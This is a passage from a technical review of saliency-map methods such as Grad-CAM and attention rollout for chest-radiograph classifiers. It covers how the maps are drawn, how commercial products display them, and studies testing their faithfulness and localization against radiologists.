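Maps can also be made from a transformer's attention weights. Each attention step has a table of these weights, which records how much every token took from every other. Attention rollout mixes an identity matrix into each table, because a token also keeps its own content, and then multiplies the tables together, block after block, to estimate how much of each patch ended up in the class token. Rollout does not use the class score, so like Eigen-CAM it gives one map for all findings. A later method, transformer multi-modal explainability, first multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the class score and drops the negative products, which makes the map specific to a finding.

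Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, compared this later method with Grad-CAM on the same transformer, which they had trained on four public collections. The transformer's AUROC for pneumothorax was between 0.84 and 0.95 on three test sets. They first removed patches from the radiographs, starting with those each map ranked as most important. On one test set, the transformer's average confidence during the removal was 0.04 with the attention-based maps and 0.12 with Grad-CAM. A lower average is better, because confidence should drop early if the patches that matter most are removed first.

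Then they asked three radiologists, two of them still in training, to look at 160 radiographs. Each reader saw the image with the network's prediction, decided whether there was a pneumothorax, and decided again after seeing a map. The readers also rated the attention-based maps useful in 99 of 210 ratings (47%) and the Grad-CAM maps useful in 82 of 210 (39%).

The gap comes almost entirely from cases where the network was wrong. When it correctly flagged a pneumothorax, readers found the two kinds of map useful about equally often, in 47 and 46 of 90 ratings. When its prediction was wrong, the counts were 41 and 27 of 90. The overall percentages therefore depend on the proportion of errors in the study, which was high. A "useful" rating is also hard to interpret when the prediction is wrong. A map that highlights a chest tube may help a radiologist see that the network has confused the treatment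 with the disease, and participants said afterwards that the maps had helped them in this way. But a reader who believes a wrong prediction may also find its map useful.

The comparison was also limited because each radiograph came with only one kind of map, so the readers rated the two methods on different images. They rated even artificial maps, drawn from the true outline of the pneumothorax, "useful" in only 19 of the 30 cases (63%) where the network was right, so 47% is closer to the practical maximum than it sounds. The readers' sensitivity rose from 61% to 64% with attention-based maps, or three more correct readings out of 135, and did not improve with Grad-CAM. Readers always saw the radiograph without a map first, so a second look at the image could explain a gain of that size.

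### Does a good method for one network work on another?

Wollek and colleagues ran both methods on a transformer, so their result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on a convolutional network. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two kinds of network by training a convolutional DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 transformer on the same radiographs. The two were about equally accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.837 on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer. They also measured how strongly the maps for flagged findings concentrated on the chest, on a scale where an evenly spread map scores 1. The median was 1.55 to 1.67 for the DenseNet and 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer.

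Chapagai and colleagues attribute the problem to the Grad-CAM map rather than to the transformer using the wrong parts of the image. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, agreed fairly well with each other about how much the transformer relied on the chest, but Grad-CAM agreed poorly with both.

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks with 1,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods varied between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM++ put its brightest point inside the box around the object in 97% of photographs with a ResNet-50 but in only 49% with a ViT-B/16, compared with 61% for a random point. Attention rollout on the ViT-B/16 gave the most stable maps in the study, which barely changed when the image was altered slightly. But a map can be stable because it responds to very little, and attention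 rollout found the object in 64% of photographs, hardly better than random.

Plain Grad-CAM did better on the ViT-B/16 in this test than the radiograph results would suggest, scoring 93% compared with 98% on the ResNet-50. The photographs are much easier than radiographs because the box around the object covers 59% of the image on average, while a nodule or a thin rim of air covers a tiny part of a radiograph. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the map lay within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored only 56% on the ViT-B/16.

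## How the map is drawn over or beside the radiograph

A class activation map is a small grid of numbers, often 7 by 7. In a few steps, software turns it into the smooth coloured picture that a doctor sees, which has tens of thousands of pixels. These steps add no information from the network, and two of them discard information about how strong the evidence was.

*CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (Dey, 2026) uses typical settings. The network, a DenseNet-121 with an added attention module, sorts children's radiographs into normal lungs, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Dey sets the negative cells of the Grad-CAM map to 0, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, colours it with the "jet" colour scale and lays it over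 the radiograph at an opacity of 0.45. The published figure shows the radiograph, the coloured map and the overlay side by side, for one image per class.

Dey does not mention rescaling, but most programs need it because a colour scale runs from 0 to 1, while the cells of a map can hold any number. The software usually divides the whole map by its largest value before colouring it.

### Forty-nine numbers across a chest

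Enlarging the map turns its 49 numbers into 50,176 pixels. Dey uses bilinear interpolation, which sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest cells. A pixel halfway between a cell with 12 and a neighbour with 0 gets the value 6. This averaging hides the grid and gives the colours a soft outline that seems to come from the lung itself.

An adult chest radiograph covers roughly 35 by 43 cm. Seven cells across that distance are 5 to 6 cm each. The 10 by 10 grid of Chapagai and colleagues has cells of about 4 cm, and the 32 by 32 grid of Wang and colleagues has cells of a little over 1 cm. (Children's radiographs, like Dey's, cover less of a body, so the cells are smaller.)

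With a 7 by 7 grid, one bright cell among zeros becomes a patch 10 to 12 cm wide that fades towards its edges. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, treated nodules under 6 mm as too small to see on a radiograph. A 6 mm nodule covers about 1% of a cell that is 5 cm wide, and the map cannot show where in the cell it lies. The peak of the enlarged map always falls on the centre of a cell, so it can miss the nodule by up to 3 cm in each direction. The error could be larger if the cell responded to pixels outside its own area, which is possible because its receptive field is much larger than the cell.

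The software also has to align the map with the part of the radiograph that the network processed. *MCADS* (2026), a research system that overlays Grad-CAM maps for 18 findings, crops each radiograph to a central square before the network processes it. For a 35 by 43 cm image, this removes 4 cm from each end. If a program stretched the map over the whole radiograph instead of the square, patches near those ends would be up to 4 cm out of place.

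### Three radiographs with the same picture

In the earlier example with four cells, the map was 12, 0, −1 and −1, and the probability was 0.82. Suppose that on a second radiograph every response in the feature map is a tenth as large. The cells then add 0.25 to the bias of −1, so the score is −0.75 and the probability is 0.32.

On a third radiograph, channel 1 responds as it did on the first. Channel 2, which counts against the finding, responds with 10 instead of 2 in each bottom cell. The score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

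| Radiograph | Map | Score | Probability | Map after dropping negatives and dividing by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 0, −1, −1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second, all responses a tenth as large | 1.2, 0, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.75 | 0.32 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Third, more evidence against | 12, 0, −5, −5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags the finding only on the first radiograph, but the three heat maps are identical, with red in the top left corner and blue elsewhere. Dividing by the maximum hides how weak the responses on the second radiograph are, and dropping the negative values hides the evidence against the finding on the third.

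Some programs include the negative values when they scale the map, subtracting the map's minimum from every cell and dividing by the range. The third map's values then become 1, 0.29, 0 and 0. Its top right cell, which contributed nothing, turns light blue because other cells were negative. On the first radiograph, the same cell gets 0.08 and is dark blue.

Dividing a map by its maximum gives it a fully red point whenever at least one cell is positive, even if the lungs are healthy. In Dey's caption, red regions "indicate highest model attention", but "highest" can only mean highest in that image. Red on one radiograph may therefore mark a much lower activation than red on the next.

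The same problem affects numbers taken from the maps. Ridwan divided each Grad-CAM map into six lung zones and averaged the values in each, to show how strongly the network attended to each zone as well as where it attended. For pneumonia, the averages ran from 0.275 to 0.673. If Ridwan had already rescaled the maps, as values in this range suggest, the averages show how the colour is spread over the lungs but are a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. In the table above, the rescaled map averages 0.25 for all three radiographs.

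A designer can keep the strength by dividing every map by the same number. With 12 as the fixed maximum, the top left cell of the second radiograph would get 0.1 and stay blue. But different findings would need different maximums. On a scale made for a nodule that fits in one cell, the enlarged heart from the earlier comparison would reach only 4% of the maximum, because its contribution is spread over 25 cells. To show evidence against a finding, the designer would need a second colour for negative cells, such as the two bottom cells of the third radiograph.

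### Colour and transparency

The jet colour scale runs from dark blue through light blue, green and yellow to dark red. It is brightest in the middle and dark at both ends, so the strongest and weakest parts of a map look much alike on the greyscale monitors sometimes used in radiology. Jet also changes hue quickly around light blue and yellow, and readers can mistake these bands for borders even where the map's values change gradually.

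An opacity of 0.45 normally means that each displayed pixel is 45% map colour and 55% radiograph. If the edge of a collapsed lung is 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, the overlay reduces the difference to 5.5. Because the jet colour scale has a colour for 0, the overlay reduces contrast even where the map is empty. This makes it harder to see the line a reader needs to check a pneumothorax flag. Software can reduce this loss of contrast by making the colour more transparent where the map's values are low, but the radiograph is then still faintest where they are highest.

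Putting the map beside the radiograph leaves the original untouched, but the reader has to find the same position in both images. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), an interview study, one radiologist wanted the marked image to be the same size as the original film for this reason. Many of the radiologists wanted to form their own impression first and then switch the heat map on and off over the image.

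### Choices left to the designer

A designer can replace the colours with a contour or a box, but either requires a cut-off, which determines how big the finding looks. Around one bright cell on a 7 by 7 grid, a contour at 50% of the maximum is 5 to 6 cm across, while one at 20% is 8 to 10 cm across. A sharp line also looks more certain than a fading colour, although both come from the same 49 numbers.

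When the classifier flags several findings on a radiograph, the program can draw a separate map for each or merge them into one. A merged map is quicker to read, but the reader can't tell whether a patch over the lower lung belongs to "effusion" or "pneumonia". If the program draws a map for each of the 14 findings in a collection like CheXpert, most of those findings will be absent from the radiograph, but each rescaled map will probably still show red somewhere.

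Most products avoid this by marking regions only for findings the network flags. The second and third radiographs in the table would then have no map, which is less misleading than a red corner. But the reader isn't shown findings that just missed the threshold, and a lung without colour may still contain something the network responded to.

Printing the probability next to the map restores some of the information that rescaling removes. Without it, flags at 0.51 and 0.99 can come with the same map. RSNA's *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* describes a reader study that varied the text, the confidence score and the image overlay, so researchers treat these as separate choices with their own effects. Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, warn that problems at the point where radiologists view AI results can add mental effort and reduce the software's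 benefit.

Whether a reader can switch the marks off depends partly on the file format. The simplest way to send a heat map to PACS, the system hospitals use to store and view radiographs, is as a secondary capture, a finished picture with the colours burned in. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, in its 2026 consultation draft *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, accepts secondary captures for now but prefers formats that keep the marks in a separate layer, mainly so that trainees can read the image before they see the program's answer. The original radiograph normally remains available beside a secondary capture, but a trainee who has seen the marked version first will already know where the marks are when reading the original.

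IHE, an organization that writes technical rules for exchanging medical data, goes further and leaves secondary captures out of its standard for AI results (IHE, 2022). Because saliency maps are so common, the standard requires viewers to handle parametric maps, which store a number for each pixel. A viewer must be able to show such a map in colour, either alone or over the image with blending the user can adjust, and to display what the numbers measure and in what units. Most heat maps don't provide this information, since jet colours without a legend have no units. The standard doesn't specify how location marks should look, although IHE notes that their form may affect how well people read the image.

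### What commercial products show

In the United States, a product's legal category determines whether it may mark a location in the image. According to the federal regulations (eCFR), triage software helps clinicians decide which images to read first and does not mark locations. Detection and diagnosis software does provide locations, and its maker must test how accurate they are.

Two companies sell both chest products that mark findings on the image and chest products that only flag the study. In the 2021 US clearance summary republished by Innolitics, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage shows the word "flag" or a blank in the worklist for pleural effusion and pneumothorax. Sectra's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, a marketplace page for a related product with European CE marking, lists heat maps or contours, an abnormality score and a text report. Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* describes a US version that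 gives a notification for the whole study and does not direct attention to any part of the image.

The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024) describes a version of the software that shows regions. The software checks chest radiographs for 124 findings and lists the suspected ones beside the image. When the user points at a finding in the list, a purple overlay appears over the area for that finding alone. A bar shows the score, the threshold and a confidence interval. The user can turn the overlay off, but it reappears when the pointer passes over a location icon in the list. A setting for greyscale monitors removes the reliance on colour. Users can report a region as wrong if their hospital has enabled feedback.

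Some findings in this product have no region. If the software identifies only the affected side of the body, it draws an arrow at that side. It draws nothing for findings whose location is considered obvious to a clinician. A finding may therefore have no purple even if the network found evidence in a particular place. The guide refers users to an appendix for a list of findings that have regions.

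hChestXR, the CE-marked product that Basar and colleagues tested, draws boxes for seven findings. A box appears only if the output reaches the threshold of 0.50, and the hospital receives the result as a secondary capture or PDF. The software can draw several boxes for one finding, but it does not provide validated measurements or counts, so a reader should not take the size of a box for the size of a nodule.

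The marked copy of the radiograph may also have lower image quality than the original. *Introduction to CXR* (2026), a guide from Harrison.ai, says that the company's viewer shows a compressed JPEG and recommends checking the findings in the PACS alongside the viewer.

These documents tell users that a region shows where the finding is. The Annalise guide refers to "relevant areas of interest", and Sectra's page refers to the location of "detected lesions". Dey calls the overlays a "visual audit trail", which is a claim about how the network reached its output.

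### Regions from detectors and segmenters

The region a product marks on a radiograph may not come from a class activation map. If developers have boxes that radiologists drew around findings, they can train a detector, a network that outputs the corners of a box with a finding and a score. If they have exact outlines, they can train a segmenter, which estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the finding. Both networks learn to predict the location, and that prediction can be right or wrong, like the label.

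The regions drawn by a segmenter or detector can look just like a class activation map. A segmenter's probabilities, coloured with jet, make a red patch with soft edges, and the boxes that Wang and colleagues drew from class activation maps look like a detector's boxes. But red in a segmenter's output marks pixels that probably belong to the finding, while in a class activation map it marks the cell that raised the score most. If a product combines a classifier with a separate segmenter, the outline may fit the pneumothorax perfectly even though the classifier flagged the image because of a chest tube.

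hChestXR's boxes probably come from a trained detector. Basar and colleagues write that the software is designed to "detect and localize" its findings, but they do not describe the network. The Annalise guide mentions convolutional networks that highlight areas but does not explain how. The US test of location accuracy compares the highlighted region with the finding, not with the computation behind the flag, so it does not show how the software produces the region either.

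IHE's standard at least keeps segmentations and parametric maps apart. *AI Results*, an overview of the standard, gives the surface of a lung nodule as an example of a segmentation and a saliency map for pneumonia as an example of a parametric map. A viewer that receives them in these formats can label them correctly. Once software burns either one into a secondary capture, a reader can no longer tell from the picture alone which it was.

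## Tests of whether the map follows the model's computation

A class activation map is mathematically tied to the class score only in some networks, and only for the last step of the computation, so researchers also test maps by experiment. They change the weights, the image or the training run and check how the map or the score changes. Most of these tests don't need radiologists' outlines, so they are consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human answers cannot be the standard for faithfulness.

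### Replacing the weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known test. It compares two maps of the same image, one drawn from the trained network and one drawn after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Replacing the weights erases everything the network learned, so if the map hardly changes, it was not showing what the network had learned.

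Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on photographs, one block of layers after another, starting at the output and taking 17 steps. Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the score like a gradient but drops negative values, gave almost the same picture throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Adebayo and colleagues compare such pictures to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. On a radiograph, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and the rim of a collapsed lung, and a doctor might well find the result convincing.

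In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothes until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the false labels. They then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. They argue, using a medical example, that a map explains nothing about how CT scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random. Grad-CAM maps changed in this test too, becoming more broken up.

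Whether a method passes depends partly on how one measures similarity. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomization. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but dropped to about 0 almost at once when they kept the signs. Grad-CAM, which they count as a pass, was among the methods that changed least on the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical pictures. Coarse maps probably score as similar because two soft blobs look alike wherever they are.

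Later work found the test both too easy and too hard. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on specially designed tasks, where guided backpropagation passed, and concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well, since two maps of pure noise don't resemble each other. It also shows that randomizing from the output downwards limits how much a map can change, because the lower layers still work and the channels with the largest responses still tend to dominate. In the earlier example with four cells, almost any pair of random weights leaves the top left cell with the largest absolute value on the map, because channel 1 responds so strongly there.

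Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on chest radiographs. When they randomized only the final classification weights, the average rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.030 for their DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for their transformer. When they also randomized the last block, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154. They count both networks as passing. The DenseNet's first result was almost inevitable, because its map is a sum of channels multiplied by the weights they had replaced. Random weights are about as likely to reverse a map as to preserve it, so the correlations should average near 0 as long as the map keeps its negative cells.

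### Four criteria on chest radiographs

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) combined the randomization test with three others. The researchers used 10,675 radiographs with outlines of pneumothorax and 14,863 with boxes around pneumonia. On each set they trained an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121, which reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94.

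The study tested eight methods against four criteria. The methods were Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, plain gradients, integrated gradients, smoothed versions of the last two, and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image.

1. Localization: the map should mark the finding better than one fixed mask, the average of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data.
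2. Sensitivity to the weights: after full randomization, the new map should resemble the original less than maps of two different radiographs resemble each other. The limit was the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps.
3. Repeatability: two Inception v3 networks, trained separately, should produce maps with an SSIM above 0.5.
4. Reproducibility: an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121 should do the same.

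For every criterion except randomization, Arun and colleagues added a stricter standard, the performance of a network trained to locate the finding. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia.

All eight methods failed at least one criterion. Grad-CAM had these results against the easier standards:

| Criterion | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
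| Localization (AUROC over pixels, map against average mask) | 0.651 against 0.730, fail | 0.809 against 0.886, fail |
| Sensitivity to the weights (SSIM after randomization, against the limit) | 0.430 against 0.435, pass | 0.369 against 0.542, pass |
| Repeatability (SSIM above 0.5) | Fail | Pass |
| Reproducibility (SSIM above 0.5) | Fail | Pass |

Grad-CAM failed all the stricter standards, so the randomization test was the only one it passed on both datasets. For pneumothorax, it passed by 0.005, while the standard deviation of the SSIM was about 0.1. Plain gradients failed the same test, with an SSIM of 0.250 against a limit of 0.239. Their maps changed more than Grad-CAM's did, but their limit was very low because gradient maps of different patients have so little in common.

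Five of the eight methods failed the randomization test on the pneumothorax data, and two failed it on the pneumonia data. XRAI failed on both, although it was the best at localization. After the network's weights were randomized, XRAI's pneumothorax maps still had an SSIM of 0.814 with the originals, while maps of different radiographs averaged 0.631. A radiologist who chose the method that localized findings best would therefore have chosen one whose maps depend little on what the network learned.

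Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues' result. For pneumothorax, however, its margin was only 0.004, and it passed only after the randomization had reached the bottom layer.

The results also depend on the images. *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) applied the same four criteria to six methods on radiographs of the arm and hand. Grad-CAM failed the randomization test but passed the repeatability and reproducibility tests, roughly the reverse of the pneumothorax result. Again, no method met all four criteria. The common statement that Grad-CAM "passes the sanity checks" is therefore true only for some networks, images and similarity measures.

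### Should two networks have the same map?

Arun and colleagues concede that separately trained networks need not share an interpretation. Two networks can reach the same AUROC in different ways. If one relies on the edge of the collapsed lung and the other on a chest tube, their maps must differ to be faithful to each network.

Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained CheXNet 50 times with the same starting weights and settings, changing only the order of the training images. For a typical radiograph, the highest of the 50 probabilities for a finding was nearly 12 times the lowest. The AUROC on a large test set did not fully reflect this variation. With average pooling, the class score determines the sum of the map's values, so networks that disagree this much about a patient would normally produce different maps even if each map followed its network's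 computation perfectly.

A low repeatability score therefore does not show whether the map method or the network is unstable. A high score can also mislead. Arun and colleagues' average mask would get a perfect score of 1 because it is the same picture for every network. The 0.976 for the networks that locate pneumothorax is probably due in part to blank space, since a pneumothorax covers little of the image and two mostly empty pictures are very similar.

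Arun and colleagues note that, because both their networks end in a 10 by 10 grid, a change in one cell can alter a large patch of the enlarged Grad-CAM map. Yet in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which used rank correlation instead of SSIM, Grad-CAM maps were the most similar of all across the same two designs.

Repeatability still matters to people who use the maps. If a company retrains its classifier, the new version may give a radiograph the same flag as before but colour a different area, and the doctor cannot tell why. Repeatability also matters for research based on a single training run. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, the overlap between saliency maps and experts' regions on CheXpert varied substantially over five runs that differed only in their random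 starting weights. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, compared how well maps mark cancers in dense and less dense breasts. After adjustment for the kinds of cancer in each group, the difference for Grad-CAM varied as much between training runs as between three network designs.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test keeps the network fixed and changes the image. The software removes pixels in order of their value on the map, highest first, and runs the network again after each step. If the map is faithful, the network's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels back in the same order, and the score should then rise quickly. Researchers usually plot the score against the share of pixels removed or added and report the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Wollek and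 colleagues ran a test of this kind when they removed patches from pneumothorax radiographs.

On chest radiographs from a hospital in Shenzhen, *CF-CAM* (2025) reports deletion areas of 0.558 for its new method, 0.587 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.617 for Score-CAM. The differences are small, and researchers who introduce a method have an interest in showing that it performs best.

The main objection to deletion is that it creates images unlike any in the network's training data. A grey rectangle over the lung may lower the score because it makes the image unusual, whether or not the lung underneath affected the original score. The fill can also look like a sign of disease. A black patch at the edge of the lung could look like air and even raise the score for pneumothorax.

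In *endoExplain* (2026), a study of colonoscopy images, removing random areas lowered the model's score. Among images with high scores, random removal lowered it more than removing the areas marked by any of the class activation maps. A drop in the score after removing a marked area is therefore weak evidence that the map follows the model's computation, unless the drop is clearly larger than after random removal.

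The choice of fill also affects which method looks best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout had the best deletion results throughout, but which of the two came first depended on the fill. The study used attention masking in the end, which stops a transformer from using the removed patches, so nothing has to be painted in. This method can't be applied to convolutional networks because they have no attention to mask.

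Jaheen's test on mammograms controls for the damage caused by altering the image better than most tests do. It covered 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, three convolutional networks, and three methods including Grad-CAM. Jaheen used a procedure called ROAD to replace between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, once starting with the most important pixels on the map and once with the least important. Both versions alter the same number of pixels, so much of the damage from the alteration itself should cancel out. In 94% to 99% of views, the score fell further when the most important pixels were replaced first. This is good evidence that the maps carry some information about what these networks used, although a map can pass just by ranking the pixels better than the reverse order would.

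*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced another answer to the objection, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the marked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images so that it adapts to the gaps, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy drops, the missing pixels carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. The test takes a lot of computing. The study trained five networks for every method and every level of removal.

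Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new networks instead of the one whose map is being tested. Suppose the original network relied entirely on the edge of the collapsed lung and its map correctly marked that edge. A new network trained on images without that edge could learn to use the chest tube instead and be just as accurate, so the map would score poorly even though it was faithful. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant sign has been removed.

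*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD also have a bias that depends on how blurry a map is. Grad-CAM maps are very blurry because they are enlarged from a few dozen cells, so using these tests to compare them with finer maps requires particular caution.

### Changing the output without changing the map

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether a network's output and its map could change independently. They altered radiographs so slightly that the images looked much the same, whereas deletion makes visible changes. They used 191,229 chest radiographs from CheXpert and seven methods, including Grad-CAM. In the sensitivity test, they altered images so that the output changed while the map stayed similar, and in the robustness test they did the reverse.

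*Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025) measures the correlation between the size of the change in the model's output and the size of the change in the map. If the two always moved together, the correlation would be 1. The best of the seven saliency methods reached 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0 to 0.25).

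Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internal workings. They altered radiographs in a way that lowered its AUROC by 8.6% but left its saliency maps unaffected. Two radiologists tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of radiographs and were right less than 44.8% of the time. A doctor who saw one of these radiographs with a wrong output would probably get no warning from the image or the map.

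Zhang and colleagues measure change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how values are spread across maps after scaling each map to add up to 1. A map on which every cell shrinks to a tenth of its value counts as unchanged, even if the program no longer flags the finding, as in the earlier comparison of three radiographs. So these results don't conflict with the algebra for networks with average pooling, where a change in the score has to change the map's sum.

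The altered images are a worst case. Zhang and colleagues designed them to separate the output from the map, so a low correlation is partly built into the test. The test shows that a familiar-looking map can accompany a very different output, but not how often this happens with ordinary radiographs.

### What a pass establishes

*Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomized the weights of three networks layer by layer, found that their Grad-CAM maps changed, and concluded that the maps give "reliable and model-dependent insights". The test supports "model-dependent" but not "reliable", because a method can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network used the image, as Grad-CAM does when it averages gradients that differ from place to place.

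Even a perfectly faithful map would not show whether the model is right. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and such networks do no better than guessing on new images. A faithful method should produce different maps for these networks than for properly trained ones, and those maps would still describe the networks correctly.

The same gap appears with a useful classifier. Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks, and both passed the randomization test. They then measured whether flags were more likely to be correct when the map concentrated on the chest. For the DenseNet-121, at the hospital that supplied its training data, concentration on the chest separated correct flags from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.484, no better than guessing.

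## How often maps mark the finding, and whether a good match means a correct output

A map can closely reflect the model's computation and still highlight an area away from the disease. Researchers therefore test localization separately, by comparing maps with the outlines or boxes that radiologists draw. The results matter because a doctor may use a map to find the abnormality that the program has flagged, or may take a well-placed highlight as a sign that the flag is right. The second use only makes sense if wrong flags tend to come with badly placed highlights.

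### Two measures of a match

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map. If that point lies inside the radiologist's outline, the map counts as a hit, and the hit rate is the share of findings with a hit. A map that highlights half the chest can therefore still count as a hit.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much the map and the outline overlap. Software first turns the map into a region by keeping only the parts above a chosen value. It then divides the area shared by the region and the outline by the total area they cover together. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

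Small findings get low IoUs because the cells of the grid are large by comparison. A network with a 7 by 7 grid and an input 224 pixels wide has cells of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a nodule of 12 by 12 pixels, about 2 cm across on an adult's radiograph, lies wholly inside one cell, and the software outlines exactly that cell. The shared area is 144 pixels and the combined area is 1,024, so the IoU is 144/1,024 = 0.14. No other region made of whole cells would give a higher IoU. The pointing game can fail too, because the map peaks at the centre of the cell and the nodule covers that centre in only a little over a third of its possible positions inside the cell.

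The same kind of limit applies to larger findings. If the region has ρ times the area of the outline, the IoU cannot exceed 1/ρ. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this ratio for a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14, with a cut-off halfway between each map's lowest and highest values. The typical box around a class activation map had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, which limits the IoU to 0.17. For Grad-CAM the ratio was 2.8. The rescaling is the likely cause of this difference, because on this network the two maps should differ only in their negative cells. A class activation map's range starts below 0, which lowers the halfway point, so more cells exceed it.

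The result also depends on the cut-off. When Qiu raised it from 50% to 75% of the range, the share of class activation maps with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%.

The choice of cases matters even more. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, scored Grad-CAM maps from an EfficientNetV2-S, another convolutional network, on radiographs from Stanford. The average IoU was 0.227 for findings that were present and that the map marked. It dropped to 0.052 when they included wrong and missed findings, which score 0 because either the outline or the marked region is empty. Published figures for the same method therefore vary a lot. *DD-CAM* (2026) reports an IoU of 0.263 on ChestX-ray14 for the new variant it introduces, 4.4 times that of Grad-CAM, which therefore scored only about 0.06.

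Hit rates leave out wrong flags, so they can measure how well a map guides a doctor to a real finding, but not whether it helps the doctor recognize a wrong flag.

### The gap to radiologists

Radiologists also disagree about where a finding ends, so a map's score should be compared with radiologists' scores. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, produced the first human benchmark of this kind for chest radiographs with several possible findings. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on CheXpert's test images. Three others, working separately, outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The study then scored these three radiologists and seven saliency methods, run on three convolutional networks, against the first pair's outlines.

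Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. With a DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% lower. But for atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists, perhaps because these findings have vague borders and the two groups of radiologists drew them differently.

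A high AUROC did not guarantee that the map marked the finding accurately. The network recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of its map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The radiologists' points fell on the device in 93%.

Wienholt and colleagues set the same radiologists' hit rates beside Grad-CAM on their newer network:

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM |
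|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.972 | 0.376 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 0.957 | 0.392 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 |
| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.769 | 0.650 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.718 | 0.308 |
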